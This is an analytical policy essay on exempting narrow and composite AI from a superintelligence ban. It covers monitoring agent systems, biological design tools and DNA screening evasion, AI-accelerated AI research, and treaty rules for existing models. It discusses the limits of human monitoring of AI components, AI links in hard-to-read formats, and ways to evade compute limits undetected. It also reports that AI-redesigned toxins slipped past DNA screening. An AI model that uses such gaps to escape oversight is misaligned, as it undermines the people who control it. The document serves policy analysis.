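### Can people inspect the links?

Aguirre thinks composite systems could be safer than a single large model. In Keep The Future Human, he proposes building systems from components that people can monitor and understand. Some components might be black boxes, but none would be close to AGI. Only the whole system would be highly general and capable, and people would keep it under strict control. He cites Drexler's AI services as one version of this idea. Such systems might take more engineering effort than one enormous network, but a cap on computation would make it worthwhile.

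Inspection works for some composite systems. Anyone who reads English can follow the Virtual Lab's meetings or see why Microsoft's panel asked a patient about hand sanitiser. An investigator could find the step where the apple system went wrong much more easily than they could find a fault in the weights of one huge model.

The main difficulty is the amount of text. Someone who reads 250 words a minute gets through about five or six tokens per second, so more than 350 people would have to read continuously to keep up with the unmonitored cluster described above. They could read a sample, or use another AI to select what to read, but then they would have to trust the selection. The links may not be in English either. In some biology systems, for example, Evo 2 passes lists of numbers to a language model. Aguirre recognises that AI systems could communicate more efficiently in less intelligible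 ways and says that human understanding should take priority, but developers have little commercial reason to agree.

He also hopes that mathematicians and engineers will be able to prove that a system has properties such as a working off switch. They can already do this for short programs, and the loop in an agent is often short. A proof that the loop never spends money without a person's approval would be a real safeguard, but it wouldn't show whether the person was approving good plans.

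The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to change the planner itself. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world without having goals. One part of it would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would answer questions by weighing what each theory predicts:

P(answer | question, data) = sum over theories of P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

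If a theory that fits the data well predicts one thing and a less likely theory predicts another, the model's answer reflects both. Training would reward accurate probabilities, so steering people towards a particular outcome should not increase the model's reward. The researchers also want to use the model as a guardrail for agents. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action would cause serious harm, and block the action if that probability was too high.

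The Scientist AI proposal mainly addresses the fear that a capable planner will develop its own aims, which is closer to Yudkowsky's concern than to Tallinn's. If a Scientist AI worked, people could trust its answers more than those of a model trained to finish tasks. But the 2025 paper describes a research programme rather than a finished system, and a Scientist AI that competes with the leading language models may be hard to build.

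A Scientist AI would also fit into the code that Karnofsky sent Tallinn, which needs a function that predicts the outcome of each action. Scientist AI would make these predictions exceptionally well. Anyone who wanted an agent could write a loop that uses them to find the action most likely to achieve a goal and then performs it. The whole system would pursue whatever goal its owner typed in, even though the predictor would still have no goals. Bengio's design could therefore make an exempt tool more honest without preventing people from turning it into an agent.

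### Possible rules and their costs

A regulator would be most accurate if it judged the whole system, because the danger depends on what the parts do together, but this would be very laborious. Twenty exempt tools can form more than a million combinations, and people often assemble them on their own computers for a single job. Requiring a licence for each combination would mean regulating the apple grower as an AI developer. More practically, the regulator could test each general model with the best scaffolding available and assume that users will find something similar. It would have to repeat the tests whenever someone invented better scaffolding.

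Banning the general model that acts as the planner would be simpler. People could still build composites like Adam and Chemistry42, but they would have to write a new coordinating program for each field. The Effective Altruism Forum post *LLMs as a planning overhang* supports part of this approach. It argues that tool-like language models are largely harmless by themselves but give any later agent a ready-made planner. It suggests slowing work on such models and speeding up work on agents, so that agents arrive before the planners become too powerful. Few supporters of a ban would accept speeding up work on agents. A ban on capable general planners would also sacrifice the benefits in medicine and physics that depend on them, and could rule out Bengio's Scientist AI.

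Lawmakers could instead limit the connections. They could let anyone ask a general model for a plan, but require a person to approve payments, orders for physical goods or changes to important computer systems. This would preserve most of the value of advice, including nearly all of what Astra did in the physics test. However, agents would lose much of the speed that makes them profitable, and tired or trusting reviewers would approve some plans without reading them. The rule would also be easy to break, since a loop may be only a few lines of code. Banks, laboratories and suppliers could enforce part of it by refusing orders that no identifiable person had approved, but no outside party could refuse an agent that only wrote and ran software on its owner's computer.

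A mixture would probably work best. Weather models, protein predictors and other narrow programs could stay exempt even when an agent calls them, because they don't make the agent general or autonomous. A general model would need separate permission based on what it can do with good scaffolding, and whoever connects it to a bank account or a laboratory would be responsible for what the whole system does. The apple grower could keep using her four narrow programs without a licence. Her language model might qualify too if it was weak enough, but she would have to approve the sales or take responsibility for them.

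## How dangerous are exempted systems for designing biology?

The apple grower's weather model can stay exempt because it does little harm whoever uses it. A program that designs proteins may be just as narrow, do exactly what its user asks and never act by itself, yet still help someone make a weapon. Aguirre's three properties (autonomy, generality and intelligence) describe how a system might escape people's control, so they are the wrong test when the danger comes from the user.

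A biological design tool is a model trained on biological data that predicts or generates proteins, genomes or other biological structures. Harmful and helpful uses often rely on the same ability. For example, a model that predicts how influenza might evolve to escape immunity helps vaccine makers prepare, but could also interest someone who wanted a more dangerous virus. A regulator therefore can't assess this risk by confirming that the model can do nothing else.

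### What the experiments found

The best-known early warning came from chemistry. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), by Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and colleagues, describes an experiment with a small American company's software, which normally searched for new drugs and avoided toxic molecules. When the researchers used it to search for toxic molecules instead, it generated about 40,000 in less than six hours, including the nerve agent VX and several other known chemical weapons. The researchers made none of them. Chemists have known about VX since the 1950s, and the hard part is getting the ingredients and handling them safely. But whether the software was harmless depended entirely on what its owners used it to find.

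Three years later, researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere tested one of the main defences against biological misuse, the software that companies making DNA to order use to compare each order with known dangerous sequences. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025), they used openly available AI tools to redesign 72 proteins of concern. They ran more than 70,000 of the variants through four screening programs, entirely on computers, and thousands passed undetected. Jacob Beal, whose team makes one of the programs, told The Tech (2025) that it had caught almost none of 10,000 versions of a single toxin.

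The researchers worked with the software's makers to fix the problem before they published. According to the engineering news site GlobalSpec, the updated programs caught 97 per cent of the most dangerous sequences. Nobody knows how many of the redesigned proteins would work, because the team deliberately made none of them. A follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026), reports that two of the four patched programs could reliably recognise redesigned proteins even from fragments of 50 DNA letters, a stricter standard than the US government's framework set. Upgrades improved the other two. These results are encouraging for the defenders, but the study still recommends new screening methods because design tools keep changing.

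In the third experiment, reported in *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (2025), Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues used Evo models to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and are harmless to people. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. Some of these outcompeted the natural phage the team had used as a template, and a mixture of the new phages overcame bacteria that resisted the natural one. Doctors hope to use phages against infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

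These phages have some of the smallest genomes known, at roughly 5,400 letters. About 95 per cent of the designs failed, and it took an experienced laboratory to find the ones that worked. Even so, present evidence suggests that Evo 2 is narrow, and models in its family can design a working virus. An exemption for narrow AI would therefore cover that ability without anyone having considered whether it should.

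### How many tools have safeguards

Hundreds of research groups build biological AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a count of 1,107 tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. In *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, the research group Epoch AI counted 1,196 models released since September 2024, most of them produced by universities.

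Only 3.2 per cent of the models in Epoch AI's database have any documented safeguard, and more than half of those are leading general language models such as GPT and Claude. Of the leading language models in the database, 95 per cent have safeguards, compared with 1.4 per cent of the other models, which is probably fewer than 20. Only 2.5 per cent of all models in the database have a documented risk assessment. A ban on superintelligence would therefore put its heaviest restrictions on the systems whose developers already check for biological misuse, and exempt the ones whose developers mostly don't.

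The low figures partly reflect how many of these tools are harmless. A model that predicts whether a drug will dissolve doesn't need a safeguard against bioterrorism. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of only the highest-performing tools, which rated 23 per cent as having high potential for misuse. Of that group, 61.5 per cent were fully open source, so roughly one in seven of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse and was free for anyone to download. The group is probably small, because 61.5 per cent matches eight tools out of thirteen.

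### Why a design is not a weapon

Sceptics reply that a computer file does not make anyone ill by itself. According to *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), someone who intends harm must have a biological idea, turn it into data such as a genome, turn the data into something alive, and then grow and test it. A design tool helps mainly with turning the idea into data.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an amateur has a 10 per cent chance of success at each of the four steps after the intention, or a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing them all. A perfect design tool raises this to 1 in 1,000. Suppose also that a skilled team has a 90 per cent chance at every step except design, where it also has 10 per cent. The same tool raises the team's chance of completing all four from about 7 per cent to 73 per cent. The tool makes both ten times as likely to succeed, but only the team becomes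 dangerous. Biosecurity researchers say that design tools mostly raise the ceiling, meaning the worst that experts could do, while chatbots mostly raise the floor by helping beginners.

The tools are also less capable than their publicity suggests. Nikki Teran interviews specialists for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers. Her *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) describes progress up to spring 2026 as steady and incremental. Biological models still perform poorly on cases unlike their training data, particularly when predicting the effects of viral mutations. Automated laboratories can repeat a fixed procedure thousands of times but can't handle the variety of tasks a human scientist does. Studies of whether language models help beginners with real laboratory work have had mixed results.

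RAND, an American research organisation, reached a similar view in August 2026. Its lead researcher told Axios that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds (Owens, 2026, *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*). But Teran's interviewees expect that within two to five years, models may design molecules, have robots test them and retrain on the results in a continuous cycle. This could remove the need for laboratory skill, a barrier that now protects everyone.

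Part of that protection is that most design tools are awkward research software that takes expertise to run. General models may weaken this part sooner. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a RAND study by Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), tested whether agents built on seven leading language models could run such tools for a user. Many of the models scored around 80 per cent when asked which tool performs a given function, but all did worse when the question described a realistic project. The agents could also operate ESM3 and a second tool, but most did so inconsistently, and they often failed because they mishandled data.

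In the same tests, developers' safeguards often stopped the leading closed models from answering, especially when a task involved viral proteins, while ESM3 never refused. When someone combines a general model with a narrow biological one, most of the protection against misuse is in the general model, which a ban would remove. A ban would make the biological tools harder for beginners to use, but would do little to stop experts who can run them without help.

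The companies' own assessments concern those general models. According to Teran, OpenAI and Anthropic both judged in April 2026 that their newest models could give meaningful help to people with some technical background, but could not match an expert's help with a new catastrophic weapon. Anthropic has disclosed five cases in which users hid their country while seeking help with enhancing pathogens or toxins (Kaelber, 2026, *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*).

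### Leaving dangerous data out

Evo 2's developers removed the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data. EvolutionaryScale likewise filtered certain viral and other pathogen-related sequences out of the training data for the version of ESM3 that anyone can download. A model can't easily predict kinds of sequences that were missing from its training data, and Evo 2 performs poorly on the excluded viruses. The phage experiment was still possible because Evo 2's developers had kept the genomes of viruses that infect bacteria.

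Filtering dangerous data out of training is one of the few safeguards that don't require monitoring users. It is also easy to justify under a narrow exemption, because it makes the model narrower. But Epoch AI points out that once developers publish a model's weights, other people can restore the ability by training the model further on the missing data. Filtering therefore works only while the developer keeps the weights private or other people lack the data or skill to undo it. Many of the relevant genomes are in public databases because epidemiologists need them.

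Filtering training data also hinders legitimate research. A vaccine researcher studying a human virus gets little from Evo 2 and has to retrain it or use another model. If every developer filtered its data, these researchers would need their own unfiltered models, and someone would have to decide who could have one.

### Deciding who gets access

Under managed access, developers keep the weights and let approved people use the model. Google DeepMind restricts its protein designer AlphaProteo to selected researchers. In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, to vetted partners including the drug companies Amgen and Moderna. OpenAI can refuse a customer, record what people ask and withdraw access, none of which is possible with a downloaded model.

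GPT-Rosalind also shows the problem with labels. OpenAI sells it as a specialised model, but it comes with an add-on that connects OpenAI's coding agent to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources. Its name and purpose would fit a medical exemption well, even though its structure is much closer to the planner and tools that the apple grower assembled.

Vetting customers is expensive, and few university laboratories have the staff to do it. Only 3.8 per cent of the models in Epoch AI's database are available solely through an online service of this kind. Companies find it hard too. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to vetted cybersecurity partners, and reports of unauthorised access appeared within days. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, describes proposals to limit the riskiest tools to researchers with relevant expertise, but suggests that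 governments may do better to start with risk assessments and voluntary guidelines. It adds that Britain may have to prepare for many people having capable tools. That seems realistic, because governments cannot recall the copies people already have.

### Checking DNA orders

DNA synthesis screening has an advantage over every rule about models. A DNA company checks the sequence and the customer, so it doesn't need to know whether the design came from a narrow model, a chatbot, an illegal superintelligence or a textbook.

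American policy also focuses on the step from computer to laboratory. Nextgov/FCW's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes guidance that stops federal funding for research making pathogens more dangerous. The guidance does not prohibit purely computational work, even the design of new biological agents, unless the work involves what the government calls an entity of concern. In effect, the United States already exempts biological design software and regulates what people do with the results, though a new group of federal agencies will monitor the software.

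NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains a stricter screening policy that the White House issued on 5 November 2026. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 letters, verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for eight years. Benchtop DNA printers must refuse any job that a verified screening program hasn't authorised. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

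It doesn't bind laboratories that use only private money. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, could extend the duty to them. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of the companies that make the DNA signed a letter in June asking for mandatory screening, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes similar efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and expects that foreign suppliers who want American customers may adopt US standards without a treaty.

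Most screening software looks for sequences similar to known threats, and analysts cited by Teran doubt that this will be enough as AI designs become less like anything in nature. They want software that predicts what a sequence does. Such software would itself be a biological model containing detailed information about dangerous functions, so a law that banned every model containing that information would also ban a promising way to catch dangerous orders.

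### A separate compute line for biology

General compute thresholds are too high to cover most biological models, so the Biden administration set a lower one for biology. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but lowered the threshold to 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. The requirement did not prohibit any models. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* found that one protein model, xTrimoPGLM-100B, exceeded the biological threshold by a factor of six and that more than a dozen others were within a factor of ten of it. The largest versions of ESM3 and Evo 2 later exceeded it by factors of about 11 and 22.

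This line tracks ability poorly. In Hou and colleagues' comparison, a smaller version of xTrimoPGLM did better than the larger one. Training the smaller version's 3 billion parameters on the same amount of data would take about 1.8 × 10^22 operations, which is below the line, so the order would have made the developer report only the larger version. Epoch AI's newer survey finds that a lack of good data limits progress in biology more than a lack of computation does, which is a reason to expect more such cases.

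The word "primarily" is also a problem. Most of the training behind C2S-Scale went into its general language model, so a developer could argue that it fell under the far higher general threshold rather than the biology one.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no later federal policy has restored a compute threshold for biology. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, the administration kept the old order's condition on DNA purchases and renewed it in another executive order, which led to the November screening policy. For AI models, a June 2026 order uses secret tests to decide which count as "covered frontier models", according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Testing models' abilities is better than counting operations, but an order aimed at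 frontier models may never cover a small program from a university.

### How a ban would treat a flu model

Suppose a vaccine company trains a model on influenza sequences to predict which new strains will escape existing vaccines, using 10^21 operations. MIRI's draft would let the company do this without telling anyone, because the training run is so small. But the draft would forbid a new Evo 2, even if its developers again left out every human virus. Aguirre's higher risk tier for virology systems would suit the flu model better.

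The Sanders–Casar bill could criminalize the flu model, even though the model isn't superintelligent by any definition and its training took a ten-thousandth of the computation that triggers the bill's pause. Roll Call reports that one of the bill's forbidden "precursor" traits is the capacity to "uplift" the design of biological weapons, and a model that predicts how flu escapes immunity might well have that capacity. The company couldn't defend itself in court by citing the model's small size or Casar's enthusiasm for medical AI.

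The company's lawyers would have one good argument, that the bill's definition of a precursor covers only systems that could lead to superintelligence, and a flu model never could. If a judge agreed, the company would escape the bill's penalties, but so would the maker of a small program built to design pathogens. Otherwise, the company's staff could go to prison, and the company could face what Sanders and Casar call "the corporate death penalty".

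"Uplift" also needs a baseline. The company could say its model adds little to the free tools weapon designers already have, while a prosecutor could compare the model's help with what a library provides. The same model might fail the test one year and pass it the next because someone else had published a better one.

The drafters could avoid all this by applying the weapons trait only to general systems and leaving specialised ones to biosecurity law. They would have to add that systems exempt from the superintelligence ban are still subject to that law. A suitable law doesn't exist yet. Lee (2026), in *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, finds no existing mechanism that ties safeguards to particular advances in biological AI, and proposes "if-then" rules that would require a specified response if tools gain a specified hazardous ability. Someone would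 first have to decide how much risk is acceptable, and Teran's interviewees complain that the field has produced many tests without agreeing on any red lines.

Under rules like these, the vaccine company could keep its model, but it might have to test the model before release, keep the weights private, give access only to researchers it had vetted, and buy its DNA from a supplier that screens orders. A company whose model only predicted how well proteins dissolve would not have to do any of this, even though the two models are equally narrow.

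## Can AI for coding, chip design and AI research be exempted?

A program that writes software or lays out computer chips can be as narrow in subject as one that predicts protein shapes, but it can also speed up the work that a superintelligence ban exists to stop, because people build AI from software and chips. Even a tool that only improves training code might bring people closer to superintelligence, whereas a weather model does not, however good its forecasts become.

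### How AI helps to build AI

The feedback loop has four steps:

1. A company has its best model write and test the code that trains AI models.
2. The faster code lets engineers run more experiments on the same chips.
3. The engineers use whatever worked to train the next model.
4. The next model is better at programming, so the company gives it more of the work in step 1.

None of this requires a model that can practise medicine or manage people. How fast the loop runs depends on how much each round saves, and the savings were small in an early example, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how AlphaEvolve has a language model alter some of the best programs found so far. An automatic evaluator, which the user typically provides, scores the new versions, and the best ones go into the next round. AlphaEvolve's uses include data-centre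 scheduling, matrix multiplication and circuit design, which are listed in *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of scientific agents, and all matter for building AI.

Google DeepMind reported in May 2025 that a scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity worldwide. AlphaEvolve also simplified an arithmetic circuit for a forthcoming AI chip and made one matrix-multiplication routine 23 per cent faster, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1 per cent. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so it was speeding up the training of the models it depends on. But at 1 per cent per round, halving the training time would take about 70 rounds.

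More recent gains are much larger. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which the company gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase.

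Research also involves choosing and interpreting experiments, so Anthropic has tried to estimate Claude's share of the whole job, using a method described in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work.

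METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at whether all this makes AI improve faster. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that recent progress was twice as fast as progress from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that the use of AI made AI progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

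If Claude had done its 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest had taken as long as before, the work would have gone only 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The estimates are rough and don't measure quite the same thing, but the gap suggests that much of the gain comes from Claude helping with work that people still lead. A rule against AI-led research would still allow that help.

### METR's time horizons

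METR's best-known measure shows how long a task AI can handle by itself. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its researchers estimate how long a human expert takes over each task, then fit a logistic curve to each model's results. The curve can be written as:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here t is the expert's time and k sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on mostly software tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour.

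The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the figure for any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. But a systematic error in those times could shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours.

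Models still do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Anthropic says that Claude is much weaker at choosing goals than at reaching them. But it argues that this may not slow the loop much, because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

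### Which of these tools are narrow?

A few tools that speed up AI are narrow by any definition. DeepMind's AlphaTensor, from 2022, used AlphaZero's method to search for faster ways to multiply matrices, and could do nothing else. Google has used AlphaChip to arrange blocks of circuitry on several generations of its AI chips, though other researchers dispute how much better it is than conventional layout software. A compiler, which translates a program into instructions for a chip, usually contains no AI.

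The most powerful tools are general models with a narrow job. Claude is one example, whether it is fixing a website or an AI training run. AlphaEvolve uses a general language model within a narrow procedure, and its users can apply it to a different problem by changing the evaluator. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), engineers used it to speed up a form of encryption on Google's AI chips.

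General models are also taking over some of a compiler's work. *JAXBench* (2026) compares XLA, Google's compiler for machine learning, with routines that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote for the same chips. With the best method, Gemini's code averaged 3.82 times XLA's speed on five routines. Sampling many versions and keeping the best produced a correct program for only one of the five, so the model needed to revise its work repeatedly.

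An exemption for "coding AI" would therefore mostly exempt general models, much as an exemption for "biology models" would cover the language model inside C2S-Scale. AlphaTensor, by contrast, would pass the strictest test of narrowness, but faster matrix multiplication makes every large model cheaper to train.

### What ControlAI and MIRI would prohibit

ControlAI's first condition, no AIs improving AIs, would stop any AI, however narrow, from playing "a major role in the research or development of improving AIs". According to *Critique of The Narrow Path* (2024), a blog post, the plan lets an AI assistant write "trivial functions" or correct typos in AI code, but not train itself by optimising its own parameters.

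Read literally, the condition would also block improvements the public would want. A hospital programmer couldn't use an AI assistant to redesign a breast-screening network, because that network is an AI too. The condition could even stop AI from doing safety research. In one Anthropic experiment, Claude agents worked on how a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable result, while two human researchers closed 23 per cent in about a week. The result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models, but banning such work might slow the research that could one day justify lifting the ban on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues answer that relying on AI to solve the safety problem is an irresponsible gamble, because early general AI may be neither trustworthy nor controllable.

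Their draft restricts research on algorithms, whether people or AI systems do it, because they estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. Any training run above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list, and inspectors would check the training code before the run started.

Suppose Claude invents a better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training. A laboratory couldn't use it in a large run until the agreement's technical body had approved it. An inspector wouldn't need to know whether Claude or a graduate student had the idea, which makes the list much easier to apply than ControlAI's condition. But the list doesn't apply to small runs, where researchers try out new ideas. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips, the most anyone could keep unmonitored, would take about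 a week to reach 10^22 FLOP. In that week, the same chips could run a hundred experiments of 10^20 FLOP each, all written and tested by a coding agent. Experiments aimed at a better frontier model would break the research restrictions, but no inspector would see them.

| Tool | A Narrow Path | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Coding assistant | Legal for ordinary software and trivial help with AI code | Existing assistants stay available, but not for restricted research |
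| Compiler | Legal if people write it, doubtful if AI rewrites it to improve AI | Legal, though some improvements may count as restricted research |
| Chip-layout software | Legal if conventional, doubtful if an AI designs AI chips | Legal unless the work would undermine monitoring |

MIRI's draft might restrict work on the compiler, because Scher and colleagues include "parallelism strategies", ways of dividing a training run among many chips, in the methods they would restrict. Engineers who work on XLA regularly deal with this problem, and a better solution would help weather models as well as chatbots.

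Chip layout matters less to the draft's limits, which are based on computing capacity rather than the number of chips. A chip twice as fast as an H100 would count as two H100s. Faster chips could still make cheating easier, because a cluster that is smaller and uses less power is easier to hide.

The Sanders–Casar bill could be harsher on coding assistants than either plan, because the first trait it forbids is defined by what a system can do for AI research. A company couldn't get its assistant exempted by showing that customers used it only to write accounting software.

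### Can anyone separate coding help from AI research?

*Critique of The Narrow Path* objects that the line between major and minor help is too fuzzy to enforce. Its example is a function that tries different training settings and records which work best. The blogger would call that trivial, and a programmer might write the same function for a crop-yield model. But an assistant that writes it in seconds also saves an AI researcher some time, and a few hundred such functions make up much of a training program. The post adds that AI companies would have a huge incentive to stretch any exception for minor help.

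The objection is sound for the tool itself. The code given to an assistant often doesn't show what the finished program is for. An assistant that refused everything that might help AI research would have to refuse ordinary work on databases, statistics and fast arithmetic. Regulators could avoid this by controlling the tool's users, the chips or the purpose of the work instead of the tool.

Controlling users looks feasible now, but it will get harder as AI supplies more of the skill and more people can do frontier research. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills today, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. In the supervision experiment, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed every experiment, for about $18,000 in computing costs. A register of experts would not cover someone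 who could write a good scoring rule and pay for the computing.

Controls on chips work better, because a company needs a large cluster to train a leading model no matter how good its code is, and large clusters are hard to hide. But faster research makes a fixed limit on computation ineffective sooner. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, the computation needed for a given ability would fall ninefold a year instead of threefold.

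Scher and colleagues accept that a catastrophically dangerous model would need controls on its use, and they say the same of AI that can substantially automate AI development. It is debatable whether leading a quarter of one company's research counts as "substantially", but at the pace Anthropic reports, AI may soon clearly meet that threshold. If it does, a treaty that left existing models free for any use would fall short of its drafters' own standard.

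Those controls wouldn't have to reach every programmer. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that AI companies use their models with something like 10,000 times as much computation as outsiders do. If that loose figure is even roughly right, inspectors could slow the loop considerably by limiting AI research inside a few large data centres. Anthropic already proposes to publish how it divides its computation between activities and to let outside evaluators check. But inspectors would need a legal right to the full records, given how much Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.

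A rule about purpose could work in the same places. The purpose of an AlphaEvolve project is unusually easy to judge, because the evaluator specifies what is being improved. If the evaluator times a step in training Gemini, the project is AI development, and if it times encryption code, it probably isn't. Large companies also keep project plans, budgets and code histories that would expose a false description. A purpose rule would be nearly useless against a small team using an AI assistant, because the team could split a forbidden project into innocent-looking requests. Stopping such a team would require limits on chips.

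Under this combination, lawmakers could exempt compilers and conventional layout software as ordinary products, and AlphaTensor and AlphaChip as narrow AI. The approved list would still apply to any new training method used in a large run, and any new chip would count toward the chip limits. AI research agents at large companies would get no exemption. A coding assistant wouldn't qualify as narrow AI either, so whether a bank's programmers could keep theirs would depend on what the law allowed for general models.

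## What happens to the general language models that already exist?

The chatbots the public uses every day run on existing general language models, and a bank's coding assistant usually does too. Lawmakers could leave these models in use and forbid only new ones, limit their further training, restrict what people do with them, or withdraw them altogether.

Scher and colleagues combine the first two. Under MIRI's draft, people could keep running every model trained before the agreement took effect, but nobody could train those models much further. Aguirre would mostly restrict how people use existing models. In Keep the Future Human, he treats powerful general systems as something "we already have" and must manage, so his liability rules, licences and limit on running speed would apply to old models as well as new ones. The Sanders–Casar bill comes closest to withdrawal. According to their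 summary, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities from AI systems and the destruction of any superintelligence. People disagree about whether any product already on sale would count as a superintelligence.

### Models that nobody can recall

Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Their draft would ban training any of these again from scratch but would still allow people to run them. It makes this exception for existing models, known as grandfathering, because the developers of many of them have published the weights, and copies are on private computers all over the world. A government can order a company to delete its own copy, but it can't find all the others.

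Arms-control treaties have required countries to give up weapons they already had. Scher and colleagues cite the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which named the warships each navy had to scrap. A treaty could also name language models, but a model can have many copies, whereas a battleship is a single object that inspectors can watch a shipyard break up. Withdrawal could work for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI runs on servers it controls, but it would fail for DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download. If a government withdrew only the models it could reach, people would move to downloaded ones, which no company can monitor or update.

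Aguirre concludes that governments should act before training starts. He writes in a footnote that a deployed system is extremely difficult to roll back. Even a developer that decides not to release an expensive new system will be under enormous pressure to use it, and someone may leak or steal the system.

Grandfathering also gives developers a strong incentive to finish their largest training runs before a ban takes effect. MIRI's draft protects any model created before the agreement enters into force, and a treaty between the United States and China could take years to negotiate. The negotiators could avoid creating this incentive by protecting only models that existed on the day talks began.

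### The limit on further training

Inspectors need a way to let a data centre run a chatbot without letting it train a better one. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest that inspectors could have the chips connected by slow cables, which would be adequate for answering customers but not for large-scale training.

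Some further training would remain legal. The draft's cap of 10^23 FLOP on post-training allows about 42 billion tokens of further training for a model with 400 billion parameters. This should be plenty to correct faults or teach the model a company's procedures.

Without a cap, grandfathering would protect much more than the models people have now. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) uses figures that OpenAI published in November to show little difference in pretraining, the main training run, between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. A company with a grandfathered model could have made the same kind of progress without breaking a rule against new models. Companies seldom publish how much computation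 they use for post-training, so outsiders can't tell how much of that progress would have fitted under MIRI's cap.

The cap also applies to each run separately, and it is unclear in the draft whether successive runs on one model count together. Inspectors could refuse to approve a second large run, but they would not see week-long runs of just under 10^22 FLOP, which an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s can complete. In a year, its owner could do about 50 of these runs on any model small enough to train on those chips, for a total of about five times the cap.

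### Are the models of late 2026 dangerous to run?

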